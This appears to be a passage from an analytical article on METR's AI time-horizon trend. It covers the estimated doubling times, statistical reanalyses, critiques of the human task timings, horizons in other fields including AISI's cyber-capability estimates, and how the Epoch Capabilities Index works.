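Growth has stayed fast, but a doubling time of 3.6 months is not evidence that it sped up again during 2026. That is about 110 days, which is between the two January estimates for TH1.1 (131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024). It is also nearly equal to the 109 days measured on the old tasks for models since 2024, so the sequence of seven months, four months and 3.6 months does not show a steadily shrinking doubling time. News reports by Faisal and Newsroom America wrongly say that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months. The original figure was seven months, and four months is close to the later estimate for models since 2023.

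The 40-hour working week allows a rough check of the new rate. Growing from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to 40 hours takes 2.9 doublings. METR's update came less than a year after that model's release, so each doubling took at most 124 days on average, close to the new estimate of 3.6 months. But Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon could have been as high as 729 minutes, the top of its interval. Each doubling could then have taken up to 210 days, about the same as the old seven-month estimate. Two models are too few to establish the rate, so METR fits a line to many.

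Timing people on tasks this long is difficult. METR would have to pay several professionals for a week or more to get one human time, and nearly half of the human attempts at its much shorter HCAST and RE-Bench tasks had failed. Faisal reports that most of the human times in TH2 are estimates. If those times were all off by the same factor, the doubling time would not change.

Estimation errors that grow with task length are more worrying. If METR's estimates are right for five-hour tasks but the tasks it puts at 40 hours really take people 20, the horizon in the comparison above would have doubled only 1.9 times, and the upper limit on the doubling time would rise from 124 to 189 days. If those tasks really took 80 hours, the limit would fall to 92 days. Even specialists find it hard to estimate a week of unfamiliar work to within a factor of two, so this is probably the largest uncertainty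 in the 3.6-month figure.

### Tasks that require judgment

METR also tested models on work that a computer can't score. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged the results. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. METR chose such tasks because automating AI research would take coding skill and also judgment, such as deciding which question to pursue and whether an experiment would answer it.

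Models were worse than people at scoring the philosophical arguments. METR's staff found none of the models' evaluation design proposals useful, according to Newsroom America. The outlet also reports that newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The newer models' rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that no proposal was useful, unless a proposal can clear the bar without being something METR would use. The ratings do show that models improved within a year, but not enough for METR's own work.

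METR's staff are well placed to judge a proposed evaluation because designing evaluations is their job. But usefulness to METR is a demanding standard. Its researchers presumably discard many of one another's ideas too, so a model that fails that standard is not necessarily worse than a typical researcher. The philosophy task compares models with people more directly, but it is less like the daily work of an AI company.

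Neither task provides a doubling time. The ratings rank models but don't measure the distance between them, so going from "clearly below" to "borderline above" can't be compared with going from five hours to forty. There are also only a few judgment tasks. Matt Putz, one of the post's contributors, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and he expects trends on them to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist not involved in METR's work, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

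The 3.6-month doubling time therefore applies mainly to work with a checkable result. The results on judgment tasks are not evidence for or against it, but they show that models with a horizon of about a week on METR's suite can still do poorly at parts of research that might take an experienced person much less time.

### Has the trend bent?

The January intervals are the best statistical evidence that growth has sped up. On the old tasks, the interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 129 to 211 days. This includes the long-run estimate of 196, so those data are compatible with no change. On the new tasks, the interval is 107 to 161 days, which excludes 196. Someone who trusts the new suite has good reason to think that growth since 2023 has been faster than the long-run average.

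But these intervals don't account for the choice of models, and the TH1.1 trend uses only 11 leading models, compared with 17 for TH1. Two of the 11 are the 2023 versions of GPT-4, so the 89-day doubling time since 2024 is based on nine models, and METR gave no interval for it. With so few models, the estimate depends heavily on the starting point. The TH1.1 horizon doubled every 113 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, but every 158 days if the starting point is o3, which was released less than two months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

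The way difficulty changes with task length may also explain part of the speed-up. Fithian found that between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks become hardly any more difficult for AI as they get longer. Ordinary progress would therefore carry models through that range quickly and look like acceleration on METR's chart. Models crossed most of the range between GPT-4, whose horizon was about three and a half minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon was an hour. This effect can't explain fast growth above half an hour, so the models released since early 2025 are better evidence of a speed-up than the jump from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

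Another possibility is that growth sped up only temporarily. From late 2024, companies released models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. If this raised the time horizon in a single jump, METR's chart would show the same slope before and after the jump. A line fitted across the jump would be too steep, and would flatten again as later models were added. If the horizon had kept doubling every 222 days, as it did before GPT-4, it would have doubled 4.4 times between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. It actually doubled 6.5 times, and a single fourfold jump would make up the difference.

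The 2025 models do not fit this simple version well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had reasoning training, so growth after it should have returned to the old rate. At that rate, the horizon would have doubled about 1.2 times by the release of Claude Opus 4.5, but the central estimates show 2.4 doublings. Growth measured from o3 was slower but still well above the old rate. The intervals for these models are wide, so the evidence against a single jump is only suggestive.

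A post on the forum LessWrong, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, proposes a more gradual version. It estimates that the horizon has recently grown about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. For example, a company that spends 1% of its computing budget on reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold by moving another 9% of the budget. Once the share is 50%, moving everything else would only double it, and any further increase would have to come from a larger total budget. Models would keep their gains, but the horizon would grow more slowly.

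METR's November figure shows no sign of this slowdown yet. Tenfold growth a year means doubling every 3.6 months, which matches METR's estimate. The prediction could still come true in 2027. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. That pattern is consistent with the prediction, because reinforcement learning is easiest to apply in those fields.

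Alternatively, AI itself may now be speeding up AI research, in which case growth could become faster still. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a separate METR estimate from November that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The doubling time fell by a similar factor of 1.8, from 196 to about 110 days, but this only weakly supports the explanation, because a shift of spending towards reinforcement learning could produce the same slope. Over the next few years, the doubling time should lengthen again if the main cause is the shift in spending and that shift runs its course, but shrink further if the main cause is AI's contribution to research and that contribution keeps growing.

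## What reanalyses of the METR data have found

METR publishes its run results and human times, so anyone can repeat the analysis under different assumptions. The reanalyses so far largely confirm the doubling times. Their estimates of individual models' horizons differ more, sometimes by a factor of two. Some critics also doubt that a doubling represents any fixed amount of progress.

### A curve instead of a straight line

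METR's logistic method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026 two Berkeley statisticians, Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, tested that assumption on the 228 tasks of TH1.1 and the results of 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line with a curve:

logit *p* = *a* − *b* · *f*(log₂ *t*)

Here *f* is a monotone spline, a smooth curve that can rise steeply or slowly but never falls. METR's method is the special case in which *f* leaves its input unchanged. The data determine the shape of *f*. All 26 models share *f* and the slope *b*, so only the capability *a* differs between them. METR had earlier tried a separate spline for each model, which did no better than the straight line, probably because one model has too few results to determine a flexible curve.

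Their second version adds item-response theory to estimate each task's difficulty, because tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. The difficulty is the value of *f* for the task's human time, plus one deviation for its family and another for the task itself. The model also accounts for similarity between repeated runs on a task. If runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure is 83%, so eight runs on one task provide much less information than single runs on eight tasks.

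A more flexible curve always fits the data it was built from at least as well as a line. Nguyen and Fithian therefore used cross-validation, which tests predictions on data left out of the fit. They split the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each statistical model to four of them and predicted the results in the fifth. Keeping each family in one group prevented a model from doing well merely because it had been fitted to near copies of the test tasks. They scored the predictions in four ways, including the Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome), and weighted the tasks in three ways, which made 12 comparisons.

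Both new versions did better than the straight line in all 12. That straight line, which used a single slope for all AI models, had itself done better than METR's standard method in 11 of the 12. But most of the gain came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, so the evidence for the curve is strongest in the middle of the range. For most individual models, the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

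That is also where the curve departs most from a line. It is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. If, for example, *b* were 0.6 and difficulty rose at a tenth of the usual rate between 3 and 30 minutes, an AI model with a three-minute horizon would already succeed on 45% of 30-minute tasks, where the straight line predicts 12%. It would need only a slight improvement to reach 50%, which would give it a 30-minute horizon. The next tenfold step, to five hours, would cross a range where difficulty rises at the usual rate. A model with a 30-minute horizon would succeed on about 12% of five-hour tasks, and reaching 50% would take ten times as much improvement, measured in logits, as the first step did, even though the two steps are the same height on METR's chart.

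Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, which they describe as entirely empirical. Their reanalysis changes the estimates for models from the GPT-4 era, moving some outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new methods give nearly the same estimates. The starting point of a trend measured from GPT-4 is less certain, because in the flat region a small error in a model's estimated ability produces a large error in its estimated horizon.

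Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' abilities (the *a* values from the second version) instead of their horizons. After rescaling, the abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be closer to a chart of ability, labelled in minutes, than to one of time horizons in the strict sense. The match would have failed if the curve had strayed further from a line.

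It could still fail for longer tasks. TH1.1 has no tasks above 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond that. If month-long tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than week-long ones, horizons would grow rapidly through that range even if the underlying improvement didn't speed up. If difficulty rose steeply there, the trend would seem to stall.

### How much METR's statistical choices matter

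In the March note that corrected its fitting code, METR also tried eleven other ways of estimating horizons from the results. Alexander Barry, who wrote the note, concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time. Few tasks were longer than that horizon, so the assumed shape of the curve mattered most for this model. These are some of METR's estimates for the model. The shared-slope figure is calculated from a percentage in the note.

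| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 h |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, giving the model extra successes counterintuitively shortens its 50% horizon. This happens because a logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 did fail a few, and the curve could fit those failures only by becoming flatter overall, which moved the 50% point to longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length, while the 80% horizon nearly doubles, to over two hours. Sharing one slope among all models is a less artificial fix, and it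 also gave the best predictions of left-out data in METR's own comparison.

Excluding RE-Bench, whose five remaining tasks are public, accounts for almost all of the drop on private tasks, which shows how much a few tasks can move a horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had never succeeded on one of the five, while Claude Opus 4.6 always did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Barry considered the scores legitimate because the model is generally good at optimization problems.

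All the alternative estimates in the table are shorter than the official one but fall within its 95% interval. Barry concluded that the mix of tasks was a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of statistics. Switching estimates affects the doubling time less than the horizon. The horizon grew from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 11 hours 59 minutes in 1,059 days, which is 7.7 doublings, or one every 138 days. Replacing the later figure with the noise-adjusted 7 hours 38 minutes shortens the horizon by more than a third but lengthens the doubling time only to about 151 days.

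The shape of the growth over time is harder to establish. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Jonas Moss, 2026) replaced METR's separate curves and trend line with a Bayesian item-response model and found that four trajectories fitted the TH1.1 data about equally well. These trajectories were similar for past dates but gave very different forecasts, so a good fit to an exponential is weak evidence that growth will stay exponential.

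Moss also concluded that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. This estimate depends heavily on how one treats variation in difficulty between tasks of the same length. The more difficulty varies, the shorter tasks must be for a model to complete 80% of them. Barry replied that Moss's measure overstated this variation because it also included errors in the estimated human times. METR's noise adjustment instead lengthens most models' 80% horizons, by perhaps 20%. If all the 80% horizons were off by the same factor, their doubling time would not change.

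### When a timing error changes the doubling time

Suppose the longest horizon grows from 10 minutes to 5 hours in 20 months. That is a factor of 30, or 4.9 doublings, so the doubling time is 4.1 months. If every recorded human time is twice the true one, the horizons are really 5 minutes and 2.5 hours. The ratio is still 30, so the doubling time doesn't change.

An error in estimated task length that grows with the length of the task changes the slope of the trend line. Suppose the tasks estimated at ten minutes really take ten minutes, but those estimated at five hours take only 2.5. The horizon has then grown 15-fold, or 3.9 doublings, and the doubling time is 5.1 months. If the five-hour tasks really take ten hours, the doubling time is 3.4 months.

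How much an error related to task length tilts the trend depends on the range of lengths the trend covers. METR argued in January that its task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so even errors related to length would not change the doubling time much. The next table shows the effect of an error that grows steadily from zero at the short end of a range to a factor of two at the long end.

| Growth in the measured horizon | Doublings | Doubling time if the longest tasks really take half as long | Doubling time if they really take twice as long |
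|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000-fold | 13.3 | 8% longer | 7% shorter |
| 30-fold | 4.9 | 26% longer | 17% shorter |
| 7.5-fold (320 minutes to 40 hours) | 2.9 | 52% longer | 26% shorter |

METR's argument therefore holds much better for the long-run estimate than for recent ones, because a mistake that would barely alter the trend since 2019 could account for a good part of an apparent speed-up over the past year.

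In the outside reanalysis of 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler allowed for the small number of attempts behind most times, for rough estimates where nobody had succeeded, and for failed attempts. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons' confidence intervals, already very wide, became only 14% wider.

The largest shift, a factor of 2.3 in either direction, came from assuming that the human times were all too long or all too short by the typical difference in speed between people. Barry's separate estimate of that difference corresponds to a factor of about 2.2. METR could easily have introduced such an error by hiring somewhat faster or slower people.

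Counting failed human attempts lengthened models' time horizons by 28 to 47%. Even if the first model in the trend had the 28% increase and the last had the 47% increase, this would add only 0.2 of a doubling to the growth between them.

ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR gave its harder tasks to more capable people, because that requires data on who attempted what, and asked METR for the data. If METR did, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and growth would be faster than METR reports. The result of under 10% is good evidence that random errors and failed attempts are not a serious problem, but it doesn't rule out this kind of error, which matters most.

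### The case against the human timings

Critics of METR's task timings have focused on the people it hired, its use of only successful attempts, and its estimates for long tasks. METR concedes part of each criticism. It says top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its contractors. It also says its figures probably overstate how long an expert would take in ordinary work, because the contractors did not know the projects. It adds that the AI agents lack the same background knowledge.

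METR's main defence is that it applies the same conventions for human times to every task. These conventions could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25, but they mostly move all the horizons together. For example, replacing the geometric mean with the ordinary average would raise the average human time by about 25%, or a third of a doubling. This defence works for the choice of average but less well for the choice of people, because different people attempted different tasks and METR can't hold their skill constant as it can a formula.

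ErnestScribbler's figures support METR's reply that counting failed attempts would increase the measured task lengths. At least for the horizons themselves, METR's selection of successes therefore makes AI look less capable, contrary to what some critics suspect.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* fits success curves to human attempts, including failures, as well as to model attempts, and defines a model's horizon as the longest task on which it is more reliable than people. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. On this measure, models would reach human level on tasks of any length in roughly 2026 or 2027.

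Human and AI curves that slope down at similar rates can produce the large gap between 1.9 and 6.8 months, because a slight rise in either curve moves their crossing point a long way. With constant slopes, the crossing point would move 3.6 times as fast as the 50% horizon if the human curve were 72% as steep as the AI curve. The result therefore depends heavily on the human slope, and so on why people failed long tasks. METR has played down its human success rates because its pay scheme discouraged persistence. More persistent people would have a flatter curve, and the crossing point would move more slowly.

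The estimated times are the weakest part of METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of the tasks in TH1.1 lack a valid measured time, and the share is far higher among the longest tasks. On tasks that had both an estimate and a measurement, Barry found that about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the measured time, so a task estimated at 16 hours could well take 4 hours or 64. In a forum comment, Barry recalled hearing that the estimates were slightly worse for some of the tasks, with only 60% within a factor of three.

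Noise of this size creates a bias even when the estimators are right on average, because the tasks with the longest recorded times will include a disproportionate number whose times are overestimates. This probably inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models. To estimate the effect, METR added more random noise to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This produced the adjusted figure of 7 hours 38 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. The method is fragile, and Barry could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. Models before Claude Opus 4.5 were hardly affected, so the bias makes recent growth look somewhat too fast.

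Barry found a smaller effect with a simpler check, which treated every task longer than eight hours as taking exactly eight. Recent horizons fell by only 10 to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours, so a few wildly overestimated tasks can't explain the long horizons. The check would miss a task that takes two hours but is estimated at six, and it provides no evidence about the much longer tasks in TH2.

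*BRIDGE* (2026) proposes estimating human times from AI results instead of asking experts. It infers each task's difficulty from which models succeed, then converts difficulty to time using tasks with known human times, such as METR's. Its predictions for SWE-bench and the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench agreed well with the available human figures. This method would save a lot of money on week-long tasks. But it assumes the link between difficulty and human time, so it can't test whether that link continues beyond the tasks people have attempted. Any bias in METR's times would also carry over to its estimates.

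The critic Nathan Witkin does not accept that agreement with other benchmarks makes up for these weaknesses. His essay *Against the METR graph*, published in Transformer, objects to the common reading of METR's chart as a sign that AI will soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. In a later reply to readers there, he argued that many human completion times on other benchmarks are also annotators' guesses, that the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and that AI companies train hard for all of these benchmarks. Several trends could then agree because they share the same errors. This weakens the support other benchmarks give METR, though shared errors would have to grow with task length, or over time, to produce a false doubling time.

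### Does every doubling mean the same amount of progress?

In an August 2026 critique that Nguyen and Fithian cite, Gregory Lewis argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps. His objection would stand even if the times humans take were measured perfectly. On a thermometer, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as the step from 20 to 30. Test scores lack this property. Someone who gets six questions right out of ten is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but not 50% better. Without equal steps, a chart can show that one model is better than another, but not whether capability is growing steadily, exponentially or ever more slowly.

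Lewis objects that although hours measure time in equal steps from a real zero, time is only loosely related to capability. On METR's suite, the logarithm of the horizon rises almost linearly with the plain percentage of tasks completed, and each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about six percentage points. o3 scored about 66%, GPT-5 about 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 about 75%. On a chart, those scores would show modest, fairly steady gains, although the horizon tripled from o3 to Claude Opus 4.5.

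Lewis suggests that the exponential trend may come from the human completion times used to measure task length. Research on human test-takers generally finds that completion times vary by multiples, and that the time needed grows exponentially with the gap between a problem's difficulty and a person's ability. A child may need a minute for a multiplication that an adult does in a second, and the adult might need weeks for a problem that a doctoral student solves in an afternoon. Few would conclude that the student is thousands of times better at mathematics than the child. If human times grow this way, steady improvement in AI will look exponential when measured in human hours.

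Taking hours literally as units of capability also has strange results. Lewis puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, at 719. Measured in minutes, the increase from one to the other was larger than all progress in AI up to Claude Opus 4.5. An increase exceeds all earlier growth whenever a quantity more than doubles, but hardly anyone would describe the history of AI that way.

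The strongest defence of METR's central claim is that it doesn't need a unit of capability. METR claims that an AI system's time horizon, the length of software task it can complete half the time, has been doubling at regular intervals. Predicting when AI will manage a month-long project requires a measured horizon and a trend that continues, but doesn't require deciding whether the step from a week to a month is "as big" as the step from a day to a week. Task length also has practical meaning, since employers pay for work by the hour. Lewis grants that this makes the horizon more promising as a measure of usefulness than of intelligence, but doubts that economic value follows it at all closely.

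Nguyen and Fithian's match between horizons and abilities also partly answers whether each doubling of the horizon is an equal step. In their model, an equal step in ability changes the logit of success by the same amount on every task, and the logarithm of METR's horizon tracks ability almost exactly. Each doubling therefore multiplies the odds of success by roughly the same factor. Lewis anticipates this reply and calls such a scale the right ruler for the wrong thing, because it measures success on a test's questions rather than the broader ability the test is supposed to represent. That seems correct, but it is an objection to generalising from METR's tasks, and it applies to any benchmark. The match also confirms that progress is steady on the ability scale and becomes exponential only when converted into hours.

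Claims that growth is accelerating are more vulnerable than claims of growth itself, because an uneven task-length scale can bend the trend line. Lewis points to the transition from METR's short SWAA tasks to the longer HCAST ones. A long task requires many successful steps, so a small gain in reliability makes a large difference. If the success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, the success rate on a ten-step task rises from 35% to 60%. Steady improvement could therefore seem to speed up as models moved from SWAA to HCAST, which they did at about the time the trend appears to bend. This would affect the comparison between the years before and after 2024 more than the growth from one hour to several during 2025, when nearly all the tasks that separated the leading models already came from HCAST.

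## Other fields of work and combined benchmark indices

METR estimates horizons from one suite of mostly software tasks, so the trend could be specific to software or to METR's choice of tasks. One check is to estimate horizons for other kinds of work. Another is to leave out human completion times and see whether models also improve steadily on a scale that combines many benchmarks.

### Time horizons beyond METR's suite

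METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates horizons on nine existing benchmarks, almost entirely from scores that were already public. METR looked for benchmarks that many leading models had taken and for which it could work out roughly how long people need. The human times were much rougher than those in its own suite, as these examples show:

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Source of the human times |
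|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in open-source software | Annotators' estimates for an engineer who knows the code |
| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | A rule of thumb: 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems |
| MATH | Contest mathematics | One METR researcher's own attempts at 28 problems |
| Mock AIME | Contest mathematics | A guess at how test-takers divide three hours among 15 questions |
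| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | The average of two experts' times for each question |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer by sight | Lengths of recorded demonstrations |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving | Driving | Distance between driver interventions, converted to minutes |

On some benchmarks, METR lengthened the task times to account for human failures. For example, people succeeded on 72% of OSWorld's tasks, so METR divided each time by 0.72, and a task with a five-minute demonstration counts as about seven minutes.

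METR's usual method needs a model's result on every task, but most leaderboards publish only an overall percentage, which can't determine both the horizon and the slope *b* of the success curve. In those cases, METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own task suite, and found the horizon that would produce the published score. It also allowed for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

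For example, an invented benchmark might have equal numbers of 5-minute, 20-minute and 80-minute tasks. At a slope of 0.6, a model with a 40-minute horizon should succeed on 86% of the short tasks, 65% of the middle ones and 35% of the long ones, an average of 62%. So a model that scores 62% gets a horizon of 40 minutes. By the same reasoning, a model that scores 89% gets 320 minutes, four times the length of the longest task.

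If the true slope were 1.2, the first model's horizon would be about 34 minutes and the second's about 130. The error is small for a middling score and large for a high one. It also exaggerates the growth between the two models, which would be just under two doublings instead of three. METR found this problem on LiveCodeBench, where the real slope is much steeper than 0.6 and the shortcut overstated the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini. When METR tried the shortcut on its own suite, the horizons were usually within 25% of the originals and always within a factor of two.

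METR needed a different method for driving, so it counted an hour without the driver intervening as success at an hour-long task. If interventions occur randomly at a constant average rate of one every *k* minutes, the chance of driving for *t* minutes without one is e^(−*t*/*k*). This chance falls to 50% at *k* ln 2, or about 0.69*k*, minutes. A car that averages an hour between interventions therefore has a 50% horizon of about 42 minutes.

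### Similar growth at very different levels

In science questions, contest mathematics and programming, the best models of early to mid-2025 had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these were doubling every two to six months. METR's own suite was in the middle of this group, with a horizon of about 100 minutes that doubled about every four months in the most recent data. No benchmark showed growth clearly slower than exponential.

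Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter, but METR found that they grew at a similar rate. METR describes computer use as about two years behind, since a 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, which take just under two years at four months each. Part of the gap may have had little to do with reasoning, as the OSWorld paper found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than three quarters of the failures it sampled. But inaccurate clicking can't be the whole explanation, because models did about as badly on WebArena, where they can read a web page's underlying structure as text.

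Growth was slower in self-driving than in the other fields. The task length that Tesla's system could handle doubled about 0.6 times a year, or once every 20 months. This figure describes Tesla's product better than the field as a whole, since METR thinks Waymo, which does not publish the necessary data, is probably far ahead.

The differences in level are easier to believe than the individual doubling times. Only a very large timing error could create a 50-fold gap, but a modest one can change a growth rate when a benchmark covers a narrow range of task lengths. On LiveCodeBench, the assumed times for easy and hard problems differ by a factor of five, or 2.3 doublings. If hard problems really took 80 minutes instead of 40, the difference would be 3.3 doublings, and the doubling time calculated from progress between the two levels would be 30% shorter.

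The agreement between fields is also weaker evidence than the number of benchmarks suggests. Nearly all the benchmarks have answers that a computer can check, and METR notes that reinforcement learning can easily improve performance on such tasks. People may also build benchmarks mainly in fields where they expect progress soon. METR points out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks barely measure. On its results page, METR says that other fields show similar exponential trends at different levels, which is a fair summary of the fields that have benchmarks.

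METR suggested that fields where AI could replace people only for seconds or minutes might reach horizons of days to weeks within five years, but this depends on the growth rate. Going from two minutes to a 40-hour week takes about ten doublings, which would take three and a half years at four months per doubling but 17 years at Tesla's rate. OSWorld was the main evidence that very short horizons can grow at the faster rate, and METR said it did not know whether other fields with such short horizons would catch up or stagnate.

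### When longer tasks are not harder

A time horizon makes sense only if longer tasks are harder for AI. So METR kept a benchmark in its main analysis only if, for at least half the models, each doubling of task length multiplied the odds of failure by 1.28 or more.

Video-MME, which asks questions about videos, did not qualify. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slow decline to 50% accuracy gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, which has little meaning. Video length is also a poor guide to human effort, because someone with a video player can skip to the relevant part.

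To test whether irrelevant footage was hiding a real effect, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on all 3,000 questions in CG-Bench, whose annotations mark the segments needed for each answer. The success rate fell by about 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of the relevant footage, but the interval included zero. METR suspects that a question about an hour of video needs no more steps than one about a minute.

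Price predicted AI success no better than video length did. SWE-Lancer consists of freelance programming jobs with known fees, and the success rate of OpenAI's o1 was not significantly related to the fee. This surprised METR, because the jobs resemble its own tasks. So even within software, the fee for a job can't simply be used as a proxy for the time it takes a human.

On GPQA Diamond, weaker models did worse on questions that took experts longer, but this relationship nearly disappeared for the best models. The few questions they still missed were not especially long, so the benchmark could no longer be used to establish their horizon. On LiveCodeBench, by contrast, difficulty rose very steeply with length. For its slope to match that of METR's suite, hard problems would have to take 40 times as long as easy ones, which METR considers unlikely. The hard problems are probably harder for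 reasons unrelated to length.

### Cyber tasks

Cybersecurity has better data because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests. The tasks require agents to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems, for example by reverse engineering a program. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

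AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others. When any single model was left out, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated an 80% doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data for roughly the same period. Because AISI used different tasks and ran the models itself, this agreement is better evidence than most of METR's cross-field comparison, although the two kinds of work are closely related.

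Two models released after the February estimate, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above the trend. AISI could not determine whether they reflected a faster trend or a one-off jump. The longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the suite could hardly set an upper limit on the model's time horizon.

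The 4.7-month doubling time also depends on how many tokens AISI let the models use. AISI capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens to keep models comparable and because success rates without the cap were too high to calculate a horizon. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the cap to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' 80% horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The trend for models released over the preceding year was also around 60% steeper, which would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9.

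A higher token cap changes the growth rate because newer models make better use of extra tokens and long tasks need more of them. Across cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, AISI found that an agent's token use rises with the time a human would need, from thousands of tokens for one-minute tasks to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and only the newest models might complete those. METR, by contrast, gave models enough tokens that their performance levelled off. The figures of 4.7 and 4.2 months are therefore close partly because the test conditions differed, and the cyber horizon may well be growing faster than METR's software horizon.

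The safety firm Lyptus Research made a third estimate by applying METR's method with the help of ten security professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours with a limit of two million tokens. That limit was about as tight as AISI's lower cap, so the 5.7-month doubling time could be too long for the same reason.

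### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids the trouble with human times by not using any. It combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and places every model and every benchmark on one scale. The method is a form of item-response theory that treats a whole benchmark much as a school exam treats a single question. Epoch AI's *Methodology* page gives the formula for the score that a model of capability *C* should get on a benchmark of difficulty *D*:

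expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The benchmark's slope *s* determines how quickly the score changes as capability rises above or falls below difficulty. Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit all the scores.

Models can be compared even if they never took the same benchmark, provided that other models connect them. Imagine an easy benchmark and a hard one, each with a slope of 0.1:

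| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not tested |
| B | 88% | 27% |
| C | not tested | 50% |

The logit of 88% is 2, and dividing it by the slope of 0.1 puts B 20 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty. The logit of 27% is −1, so B is 10 points below the hard benchmark's difficulty. The hard benchmark is therefore 30 points more difficult than the easy one. A's capability equals the easy benchmark's difficulty and C's equals the hard one's, so C is 30 points more capable than A.

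The comparison depends entirely on B. If B's developer had trained it specifically on the easy benchmark and raised its score to 95%, the hard benchmark would appear 39 points more difficult than the easy one, and C would gain nine points on A although neither had changed. With hundreds of models and dozens of benchmarks, such distortions partly cancel out, unless many developers train for the same benchmarks.

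The formula uses only differences between capability and difficulty, so the numbers are arbitrary. Epoch sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to get a rating, because a score close to 0% or 100% barely narrows down the model's capability.

Equal gains on the index can look like a slow climb on one benchmark and a sudden breakthrough on another. WeirdML and ARC-AGI are about equally difficult, at 145.4 on the index, but Epoch AI gives WeirdML a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. A model needs about 35 more points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and about 13 on ARC-AGI. At 14 points a year, that rise would take two and a half years on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI.

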